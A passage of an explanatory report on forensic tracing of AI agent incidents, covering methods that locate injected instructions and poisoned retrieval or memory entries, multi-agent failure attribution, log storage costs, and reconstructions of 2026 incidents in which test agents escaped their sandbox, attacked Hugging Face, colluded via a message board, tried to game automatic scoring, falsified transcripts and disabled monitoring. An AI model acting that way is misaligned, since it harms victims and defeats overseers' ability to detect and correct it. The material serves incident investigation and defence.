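If several passages lead the model towards the same output, they share the attention and each looks less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, so that competing passages appear together less often.

Both papers, from the same research group, used two kinds of test. In one, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction five times into a long document, such as a set of Wikipedia paragraphs from the MuSiQue dataset. In the other, they added five false texts per question to a database of millions, and the model received the 50 texts that best matched the question. Each cell below gives the precision and recall for malicious passages, then the time per output, all with Llama 3.1 8B.

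| Method | MuSiQue, injected instructions | HotpotQA, false texts |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 17%, 13%, 192 s | 27%, 27%, 27 s |
| Testing each passage alone | 94%, 77%, 4 s | 77%, 77%, 2 s |
| TracLLM | 94%, 77%, 404 s | 80%, 80%, 135 s |
| AttnTrace | 99%, 81%, 22 s | 95%, 95%, 8 s |

Removing one passage at a time did badly because the remaining malicious passages could still produce the output. Testing each passage alone did nearly as well as TracLLM with a small fraction of the computation, but only because each malicious passage was enough by itself. When Wang, Zou and colleagues split an attack into two texts that worked only together, testing each text alone found 14% of the injected instructions and 36% of the false texts, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%.

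The recall figures for MuSiQue understate how well the methods performed. Every method selected exactly five passages, but some inserted instructions ran across two passages. The published precision and recall imply about six malicious passages per document, so no method could have reached a recall much above 82%.

Because these methods always name five passages, they also flag passages when nobody has tampered with anything. If one of 200 passages was malicious, four of the five named would be harmless. The bank could replay all 32 combinations of the five ten times each, which would take 320 runs instead of 2,000.

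AttnTrace needs access to a model's internals, so the researchers ran it on Llama to trace outputs from closed models. It still found 92% of the malicious passages when the outputs came from GPT-5.

To test whether an attacker could evade AttnTrace, Wang, Geng and colleagues optimised malicious texts to attract little of the model's attention while still controlling its output. The best of these attacks succeeded 98% of the time, but AttnTrace ranked the malicious text first in every successful case. Splitting an instruction into four scattered pieces was better at evading it. AttnTrace then found 77 to 87% of the pieces when it named five passages, and 88 to 98% when it named ten, though over half of those ten were harmless. The researchers had to leave out the user's instruction for this second test, because with it included, current models mostly resisted the attack. Others might devise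 better attacks than the method's developers did.

TracLLM provably finds the texts responsible for an output if there are no more of them than the number it reports, and if either all of them are needed to produce the output or any one is enough. A real context can mix these two cases, which the proof doesn't cover.

### RAGForensics and the rest of the library

TracLLM and AttnTrace search only the text that the model read. If an attacker has placed ten hostile documents in the bank's library and the assistant retrieved two, the other eight could still mislead it later. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which searches the library itself, starting from a user's question and the bad output. It retrieves the five texts that best match the question and asks a language model whether each one tries to induce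 that output. It removes any flagged texts and retrieves again until it has five clean ones. If five poisoned texts rank ahead of the clean ones, this takes ten short calls to a model, and it never requires access to model weights.

RAGForensics classified 97.4 to 99.6% of texts correctly on three question-answering datasets, with 50 incidents for each of three attacks. Zhang and colleagues then tried to deceive the model that judges the texts by adding a sentence claiming that the text leads to the correct answer, or by inserting the correct answer itself. Accuracy stayed at 96.4% or above.

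The model judges one text at a time, so attacks spread over several texts are harder to trace. Wang, Geng and colleagues report that RAGForensics matched AttnTrace on standard attacks but did poorly on instructions split into pieces. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGForensics can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors, because the bad output then contains no clue about what to look for.

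The method's final check is to remove the flagged texts and ask the original question again. If the same bad output appears, those texts weren't the cause, or at least not the only one. The bank would then have reason to look at the system prompt, the loan file and the weights.

### Poisoned memory

If the assistant keeps notes, the cause can lie many sessions back. Suppose that on day 12 it read a letter uploaded by somebody posing as an adviser, and saved the note "Loan papers go to this address". On day 40 it retrieved the note before sending the email. Replaying the day 40 session without the note would stop the email, but the note looks like the assistant's own work.

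Finding a poisoned memory entry seems feasible. In Wang, Zou and colleagues' test on an agent that works with medical records, three of the 50 memory entries in the context were poisoned. TracLLM found 98 to 100% of them, and removing the five entries it identified cut the attack's success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%. The test didn't cover how the poisoned entries got into the memory.

To trace the harmful action to the input responsible, the bank needs a record of each memory write, including the session that made it and the text the assistant had read by then. It can then replay day 12 without the letter and see whether the assistant still saves the note. If the assistant had merged several notes into a summary on day 25, the bank would have to test that step too.

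HANSARD would record an agent's memory writes in a log the agent can't control. It would also raise an alarm when a write depends on untrusted, unverified text, because from then on the system treats that text as its own knowledge.

### Which agent, and at which step

Some companies divide a task among several agents. If one agent at the bank searched, another drafted the email and a third checked it against policy, investigators would need to know which one went wrong and when. The Who&When benchmark tests methods for identifying this from logs of failed tasks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the benchmark's three baseline methods, in which a language model reads the whole log at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly halves the section to be searched. Even the most capable models tested were very poor at finding the step where the error occurred.

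*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why identifying the responsible agent and identifying the responsible step need separate scores. An agent may act many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. If two agents take ten turns each, a random guess names the right agent half the time and the right step one time in 20.

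Later methods give the language model less of the work, or test its answer:

- AgentRx has a model write down rules that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them, and passes the list of violations to a judge.
- *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert each step into numbers, and a separate network then scores how anomalous the step is. Its developers report significantly better results on Who&When than methods based on language models, at much lower cost.
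- DoVer edits the suspected step and checks whether the failure disappears, according to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026).

DoVer's approach is the most convincing for the bank because it tests a suspicion by intervening. A high score from StepFinder shows that a step was unusual, but the decisive step in an attack may not be unusual. Results on failed tasks may also be a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker may have designed the harmful step to look competent.

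Researchers also disagree about which step counts as the failure. The *Mechanistic Study* uses the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose the drafting agent copies the wrong address at step 3 and the checking agent approves it at step 7. The failure is at step 3 under the first definition but at step 7 or later under the second, because until then somebody could still have corrected the address.

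Redundancy causes the same problem with agents as with passages. Suppose two interchangeable agents could each have sent the email, and the second did nothing because the first had already sent it. If the investigator removes either agent from the replay, the other sends the email, so neither seems to matter. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this redundancy "attribution laundering". To solve the problem, they repeat the replay with the second agent held to what it originally did, which was nothing. Removing the first agent now prevents the email, which identifies that agent as a cause.

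They also propose a number that shows when harm came from the combination of agents:

ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(each)) / v(all)

Here v is how much the probability of harm falls when the investigator removes one agent, or all of them together. For the two interchangeable agents, ρ = (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. If sending the email had required both agents in sequence, removing either would have prevented it, and ρ = (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1.

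### What a replay can't reproduce

Rounding differences can change a replay's wording, as they do when the bank checks which model was running. When the bank replays a run without the suspicious passage to trace a cause, the assistant may also take steps it didn't take in the original run. For example, it might search for "registered advisers", and the trace has no result for that search. The bank could run the search now, but staff may have edited the library since day 40.

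The usual solution is to give the agent the recorded tool results instead of letting it call the real tools, and to simulate any action with outside effects. Vispute and Kadam call this mock replay and propose it for comparing new models or prompts on past cases. If the agent makes a call that the original run didn't, the bank needs a dated copy of the library or must mark that replay as inconclusive.

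TracLLM largely avoids the problem by computing how probable the recorded output would be in the altered context, instead of letting the model choose a new action. The bank could do this for the email call alone, with one pass through the model instead of ten replays. But the calculation covers only the exact wording of that email. In the altered context, the model might be less likely to write that email but as likely as before to send the file in a differently worded one.

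A company that rents its model may be unable to replay an interaction properly if the provider has updated the model without telling it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial firm whose rented assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can replay conversations against the prompts and documents it controls, but only the provider can check whether somebody poisoned the fine-tuning data.

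### The assistant's own explanation

The reason recorded on day 40 was "The customer wants the adviser to have the file." This may be sincere, if that word applies to a model, but it doesn't mention where the address came from. HANSARD stores such statements but doesn't treat them as evidence of cause. Sardianos and colleagues cite research showing that models' stated reasons often don't match what determined their behaviour.

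An attacker can also influence a model's explanation of which texts led to its answer. Wang, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite the texts behind its answers. On three datasets containing malicious false texts, these made up 77 to 88% of the texts it cited. After the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to the false texts, their share fell to 37 to 55%.

The recorded reason can still save work. If the assistant had written that it took the address from a list of advisers, the bank should test that list first. If the model wrote its reason before calling the tool, the reason was also part of the context for that call, so the bank can test it like any other input, by deleting or replacing it and replaying the run.

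### Reporting an uncertain finding

HANSARD limits what investigators may claim according to the evidence they have, in four tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the trace | None, only a hypothesis to test |
| E1 | A sealed trace from one independent recorder, with proof that nobody altered it or left gaps | What the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays with a stated margin of error and the extent of the search | What caused the harm |
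| E3 | E2, plus independent recorders under separate control | Which person or organisation was responsible |

Suppose the email appears in all ten replays with the second passage and in none of the ten without it. If the bank treats the first result as certain, the passage raised the probability of the email by at least 0.69, the lower end of the 95% interval. HANSARD requires that figure to exceed a threshold set in advance. With a threshold of 0.5 and a sealed trace, the bank could report at tier E2 that the passage caused the email. To name the employee who edited the document, it would also need evidence from a recorder it doesn't control, such as an outside login provider. If the search had found nothing, the bank would report that it found no cause in the combinations it tried, which wouldn't clear anybody.

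The operator has to arrange for these records before an incident, because later work cannot raise the tier. HANSARD also reports cause, responsibility and accountability separately. It divides responsibility among the agents by Shapley value, and assigns accountability to people and organisations according to what they could have foreseen and controlled. It does not give a verdict, partly because a study of human judgements found no formal measure of responsibility that consistently matched them.

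Nobody has yet tested HANSARD on an incident. Sardianos and colleagues describe it as "an architecture, not a system", and consider its largest gap to be determining when a replay is valid. They haven't measured what it would cost to run, or calibrated ρ. Operators often run duplicate agents for reliability, and these would look just like attribution laundering. Sardianos and colleagues recommend withholding tier E2 for a rented model that may have changed since the incident. A bank in that position could report what its assistant had read before sending the email, but not which passage made the assistant send it.

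## What investigators could reconstruct after the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Several organisations then tried to work out what had happened, each from different records. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a software flaw. They escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI ran the test, and between 11 and 13 July they gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had not intended any of this. None of the bank's five candidate causes covers such a case, in which a model exceeds its authority without an intruder.

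### What Hugging Face rebuilt

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when its alert-sorting software, which uses a language model, connected several signals. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. The agents had been active over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change suggests that the problem was a slow response rather than missing records.

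A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's own logs could not have supplied all of them because the agents had worked from a machine outside both companies. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion, then matched the commands in them with its own platform records.

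According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 4,900 of the actions, or 28%, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. Few of these are likely to have left a trace in Hugging Face's own logs, so most are probably known only from the outside machine. The total is a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only part of the agents' logs. Actions that appear only in those logs are less certain than the rest, because the agents controlled the machine that held them.

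Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Every destructive command the agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud services included an argument that simulates the command without carrying it out. A log that recorded the names of the commands but not their arguments would have looked like evidence of serious damage.

Hugging Face used language models to read the logs, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Its disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis.

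Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data got out.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI describes three alerts in its technical report on the incident. Two of them came before the attack.

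| Date of alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Network scanning by agents in an ExploitGym run, which were also leaving one another messages on an internal server | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level break-in on the same server | Took the server offline, kept its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials |
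| 19 July | Unusual account activity connected with the rebuilt server | Stopped the tests and, on 20 July, found the link with Hugging Face |

On 27 June the records were good enough to act on. Responders had traced the scanning to a particular test and knew that its agents were using their software package server as an improvised message board, but they let the test continue. This may have been an easy mistake, because agents in a test of hacking ability are supposed to do things that would set off a security alarm anywhere else.

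OpenAI acted on 5 July without putting together everything its staff knew. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May, and the staff who responded on 27 June had also seen the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. The company repaired the server, cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day.

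OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It also says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if that's right, an alert alone would not have been enough, since the company had one two weeks before the break-in and kept the test running.

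### How the two companies connected their cases

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's first notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their evidence on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. While investigating the previous day's alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an account the agents had been using on an outside storage service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also come across the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server, so each company had held part of the evidence.

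The two companies' logs had no common identifier. The match was possible only because the agents left the credentials in an account that both companies came across, and because OpenAI saved the files before removing them. OpenAI may also have learned more from the hostname than Hugging Face could, because it knew its own server. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say researchers have barely studied how to handle evidence across organisations.

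The account names didn't help investigators either. The agents had found working credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet, so the logs would have linked the agents' actions to those users. The bank's logs would be misleading in the same way if somebody had stolen account 208. The bank could trace the email more easily, because the sending and receiving mail systems normally both log an identifier for each message. It could send that identifier to the outsider's mail provider and ask what happened to the file.

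### What METR and Redwood found in the transcripts

The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

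OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would miss agents that used the board without attacking anyone, so the transcripts couldn't be used to estimate what share of the board's users joined the attack. METR pointed out the limitations, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a search for use of the board. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report as a result.

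The researchers checked for missing transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. However, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments had been reset. Overall, METR believes it had a bit over 90% of the board activity. Some agents had also communicated through other services, which the copy of the board didn't cover.

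The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates are good enough to graph activity by the hour, but might not be good enough to determine which of two agents acted first. The bank's trace shows that order to the second. METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

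The board is imperfect evidence because agents could have altered it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July they had gained administrator rights on the cluster of machines that held it. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and it thinks significant alteration is unlikely. METR had to rely on judgement because no outside witness held hashes of the messages, which would have exposed any change to earlier ones.

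Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of METR's transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. These statements conflict unless METR's transcripts and those logs are different records. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so METR gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. METR describes these agents as often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and in one case did not say explicitly that the agent's behaviour was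 malicious.

The analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found no case of the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. Investigators who have a choice should use a different model from the one under suspicion, or at least have a second model repeat the important parts of the analysis.

METR also worked within limits set by OpenAI. The two agreed on seven questions for METR to investigate, which did not include how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well it had responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000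 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

### The Australian government websites

OpenAI's agents had also been active on Australian government websites. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data there in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) describe what their security firm could establish as an outsider, using only public data, in 48 hours in late September. Much of the evidence consisted of traces that other services happened to have kept, such as archived web requests and a saved copy of a wiki message that an administrator had deleted. The traces suggest that somebody had given the agents a research task involving health and prescription statistics.

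The firm found that agents had retrieved prescription figures from a pre-production version of an Australian Institute of Health and Welfare website. As far as the investigators knew, those figures were already public. On some other sites, they found attempts to read files that might hold non-public information, but no evidence that any succeeded. Some records were erased or inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data. The public evidence therefore neither supports nor contradicts California's allegation.

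The delays in the two cases are hard to compare. Hugging Face cut the agents off two days after they got in, and OpenAI told it about the likely connection a week later. For the Australian sites, the outside investigation came about three months after the alleged access in June. OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organisations, but IBTimes UK gives no date for the discovery or for a notice to the Australian government. Without those dates, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had no record of the access, had one that nobody connected with the government sites, or knew and waited.

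### How access limited the findings

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a process model that takes an investigation from collection through preservation and analysis to reporting. The table applies their three kinds of access to these cases.

| Investigator | Access | Could establish | Could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | White box: models, training runs, transcripts, internal logs | Which models took part, and how their behaviour had changed during training | The full effect on other companies, without their logs |
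| METR and Redwood | Grey box: transcripts and messages, without weights or training records | How the agents cooperated, and what reasons they gave | Where the behaviour came from |
| Hugging Face | Its own logs and some of the agents' logs, but nothing from inside the model | What the agents did on its systems | Whose agents they were, before 20 July |
| Majid and colleagues | Black box: public traces of the agents' behaviour | Attempts, and access to some pre-production sites | Whether the agents had reached sensitive data |

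Hugging Face does not fit Dehghantanha and Homayoun's model well. It had no access to the AI system, which would put it in the black-box group with the least certain conclusions, yet it had some of the best evidence of the damage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their model with a company that uses an AI system, the system's provider and an outside regulator, but not with a victim of somebody else's agents. They do say that the three categories are idealised and that real access is often a mixture.

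Investigators' conclusions about the agents' motive depended on which records they could access. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the solutions to the test. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. METR's explanation is probably better, because although a model's stated reasons can be misleading, these agents discussed their cheating openly and did little to disguise their reasoning.

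Only OpenAI could look for causes in the training. It found that the main model had begun to probe its surroundings more often during one of its training runs, which sometimes rewarded this behaviour. It also blames impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Messages from other agents also seem to have contributed, much as a document containing instructions could have influenced the bank's assistant.

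To find out how much each factor mattered, investigators would have to replay the runs with one factor changed. OpenAI ran similar, preliminary experiments after the incident. It reports that models attacked systems outside the test less than 1% as often when they ran with the system prompt and software of its commercial coding product. METR could not run its own experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to it. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but a replay then requires a secure place to run the model and permission for outside investigators to use it.

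### What has emerged since October

Investigators with only black-box access to a model depend on its provider for anything beyond the model's visible behaviour, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is no standard procedure for such disclosure. California's attorney general had the power to issue subpoenas but complains of receiving little information. The state's lawsuit of 16 November alleges that OpenAI answered with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

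According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. If both figures are right, outsiders could have examined at most about a third of the known cases. The figure of 80 is the company's own count of incidents, and IBTimes UK cautions against reading it as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

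The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents can do that, a period without alerts is poor evidence that nothing happened.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped before the July attack. Agent transcripts can't settle this, because the accusation concerns what employees knew and decided. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to the inquiries under way in the US Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and several states. They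 argue that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour and neglect the test environment and management's decisions risk helping the company defend itself.

To answer that objection, investigators would need to know who decided on 27 June that the test could continue, what that person had read, and who approved the restart on 7 July. The bank should keep the same details for its own alerts. If its software had flagged the email on day 40 and an employee had dismissed the alert, the record should name the employee and show when and why they dismissed it, and what evidence was on their screen.

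## The cost of storing the records

The size of an agent's log is the product of five numbers:

V = runs per day × steps per run × tokens stored per step × bytes per token × days kept

The third number is easy to underestimate, because agent software resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. After each tool call, the software adds the call and its result to the context, where they stay until the task ends. In the coding tasks studied in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025), the software sent the model about a million tokens per task in total.

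Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each. A log that stores the full context every time contains:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 tokens

If each entry instead contains only the new text and a reference to the previous step's context, the log contains 2,000 × 100 = 200,000 tokens, about 50 times fewer. For a run of n steps the ratio is (n + 1)/2, so longer runs save proportionally more storage.

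At 4 bytes a token, the run takes up 40 MB or 0.8 MB. A provider with a million such runs a day would write about 40 TB or 0.8 TB daily, or 3,600 TB or 72 TB over a 90-day retention period. Runs of this length are plausible, since *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* puts long tasks at over 100,000 tokens.

### What agent software stores by default

Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured what eight agent frameworks leave on disk. They sent the same scripted run through the seven that save anything, and the stored sizes differed by a factor of 6.7.

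In another test, an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times. The LangGraph framework left 323 MB on disk, and AutoGen left 102 MB. Three frameworks saved the full history at every step, and their storage grew with the number of rounds raised to a power between 1.74 and 1.95. The sum above predicts a power close to 2. Frameworks that limited the history, or added each message only once, grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The exponents are approximate because the test covered only four run lengths.

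A larger log isn't necessarily better evidence. Yu and colleagues checked 194 model calls from six of the frameworks and could rebuild the exact conversation behind every call, although the logs ranged from 0.33 to 5.10 MB per task. But only two of the six frameworks had saved the system prompt. Three others kept it in the program's code, so a bank using one of those three couldn't tell from the stored conversation whether somebody had altered the prompt.

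Operators should measure the size of the records from their own runs, because sizes vary widely. In a working system that prepares price quotes, the median task produced 715 KB of records, but one task in ten produced 81 MB or more.

### Checkpoints

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 2 bytes each. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the developer also needs the optimiser's state, which includes running averages used to calculate the next adjustments to the weights. At an assumed 16 bytes per parameter, the full training state is 16 TB, and daily copies for 90 days come to about 1.4 petabytes. Daily copies of the weights alone would take up 180 TB and would be enough for bisection, but not for re-running part of the training. Writing 16 TB at 10 GB a second takes about 27 minutes, and training may have to pause during that time.

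The bank's checkpoints are far smaller. If its model has 8 billion parameters, each copy of the weights is 16 GB, and all 64 checkpoints from its four fine-tuning runs take up about 1 TB.

The size of logs about individual training examples is harder to predict. FG-Trac's logs averaged about 20 KB per photograph but 1.2 MB per brain scan in the autism dataset. At those rates, logs for the 20,000 conversations used to train version 3 would take up between 0.4 and 25 GB.

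### Prices in 2026

The table uses three US list prices:

- Amazon's standard S3 storage costs $23 per TB a month for the first 50 TB, $22 for the next 450 TB and $21 beyond that, according to Toor of the storage vendor Cloudian.
- Backblaze B2 costs $6.95 per TB a month, according to its competitor Akave.
- Amazon's Deep Archive, for data that customers rarely read, costs about $0.99 per TB a month.

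Deep Archive charges for at least 180 days of storage, according to AWS's *Amazon S3* price page. A customer who deletes records after 90 days therefore pays for twice the time they were stored, and the table includes this.

| Kept for 90 days | Volume | S3 Standard, per month | Backblaze B2, per month | Deep Archive, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million runs a day, full context at every step | 3,636 TB | $76,900 | $25,300 | $7,200 |
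| The same runs, each part once | 72 TB | $1,630 | $500 | $143 |
| Daily training states, trillion parameters | 1,440 TB | $30,800 | $10,000 | $2,850 |
| Daily weights only | 180 TB | $4,010 | $1,250 | $356 |

These costs cover one copy and exclude charges for requests and data transfer. Request charges can exceed the storage charge if the operator saves every part as a separate file. The provider above would write 100 million parts a day. At the $0.005 per 1,000 writes in one of AWS's pricing examples, those writes would cost $500 a day, or about $15,000 a month. Saving each run's parts in one file would reduce the request charge to $5 a day.

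Operators can't count on storage becoming cheaper. In *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing*, Kannisto (2026) announced that his storage company would raise its price from €7 to €7.95 per TB in August. He blamed higher equipment costs and said the prices of large hard drives had more than tripled in a year.

### Searching the records

An investigator may need to find every conversation that mentions the outsider's address. Reading 72 TB at 1 GB a second takes 20 hours, and reading 3.6 petabytes takes 42 days. The operator can split the work across many machines or build an index beforehand, though the index also takes up space.

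*DEHYDRATOR* (Ying, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports storage sizes and query times for provenance graphs of operating-system events. Its seven graphs averaged 1,599 MB as plain tables, 1,770 MB in the graph database Neo4j and 1,818 MB in PostgreSQL, a conventional database. Following links four steps back from the busiest quarter of the starting points took an average of 67 seconds in Neo4j and 487 seconds in PostgreSQL.

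Writing the records takes far less time, only milliseconds per tool call in the tests of Aegis.

### Deduplication and compression

Deduplication stores each block of text once, under its hash, and replaces every other copy with a reference. Yu and colleagues wrote a program of about 300 lines that deduplicates agent logs and compresses the blocks, making the logs 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller. Ordinary deduplication software might have found almost nothing to remove from a LangGraph database, because the database splits long texts across pages at different points, which hides the repetition. When the researchers compared the database's raw bytes, each piece of content seemed to appear 1.01 times on average, but the figure was 12.1 when they read the individual entries.

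All 310 files passed the restoration checks, but for databases and structured text, these checks compared the contents, not the exact bytes. A restored file might not match the original's hash. The bank can avoid this by hashing each log entry separately. It also needs backups, because losing the only stored copy of prompt revision 19 would remove the text from every trace that refers to it.

Some repetition is only partial. *TraceLite* (2026) found that 41.75% of the results returned to coding agents overlapped with another result in the same run, for example because an agent had opened the same file twice. Software that deletes the second reading, instead of replacing it with a reference, destroys the evidence of whether the file changed in between.

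Compressing a whole log as one archive can save even more space:

| Framework | Default log per task | Deduplicated | Compressed as a whole (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 5.10 MB | 0.50 MB | 0.04 MB |
| AutoGen | 2.49 MB | 0.07 MB | 0.02 MB |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.33 MB | 0.07 MB | 0.02 MB |

This kind of compression loses no evidence, but an investigator has to unpack an archive before reading any of it. Searching millions of conversations quickly is therefore impractical without a separate index. The tasks in this test made agents reread the same files, so other logs may shrink less.

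### Reducing a provenance graph

Operating-system logs are much bulkier than conversations. Ying and colleagues' datasets averaged 39 GB of raw logs for 6.7 hours of activity. Converting the logs to graphs reduced them to 1.6 GB, mainly because the graphs keep only a few fields, such as program and file names, operation type and time. Their system, Dehydrator, then reduced the graphs by a further 84.55%, to 247 MB, without losing any information.

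Only the first of these steps can damage an investigation. Dehydrator's graphs have no field for a command's arguments, which investigators needed to interpret the destructive commands in the Hugging Face attack. Operators can add such fields, but the graphs then take up some more space.

Dehydrator stores the graph partly in a small neural network, with a table that corrects the network's errors. Most of the saving comes from simpler encoding, such as replacing long names with short numbers and grouping all the events that affect one file or program. Adding the network made the stored data larger. Storing a graph took 53 minutes on average, compared with 21 seconds in Neo4j, so Dehydrator is better suited to storing old records than to investigating an attack in progress.

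Other methods remove events from the graph:

- Causality-preserving reduction merges repeated events if the program received no new input between them. According to *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, it preserves the graph's connections but saves a limited amount of space.
- Dependence-preserving reduction removes more, and keeps only what an investigator needs to trace backwards to causes and forwards to effects.
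- Attack-preserving reduction, described in *ProvG-Searcher* (2023), discards activity that seems harmless.

After the first two kinds of reduction, an investigator can still tell that a program read the loan files, but may not be able to count how often. Ransomware detection, for example, relies heavily on records of programs reading and writing files, and Ying and colleagues warn that pruning may remove those events. *ProvG-Searcher* adds that graphs reduced in this way are poorly suited to training software to recognise patterns of activity. Attack-preserving reduction carries a greater risk, because it may discard the evidence of an attack nobody thought to look for.

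### Sampling

Keeping 1% of sessions cuts storage by 99% and works well for monitoring quality. A provider with a million sessions a day would keep 10,000. If 2% of all answers were wrong, the sample would usually give an estimate between 1.7% and 2.3%.

A sample this small will usually miss a single attack. If k sessions are compromised, the chance that it includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

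| Compromised sessions | Chance of keeping at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

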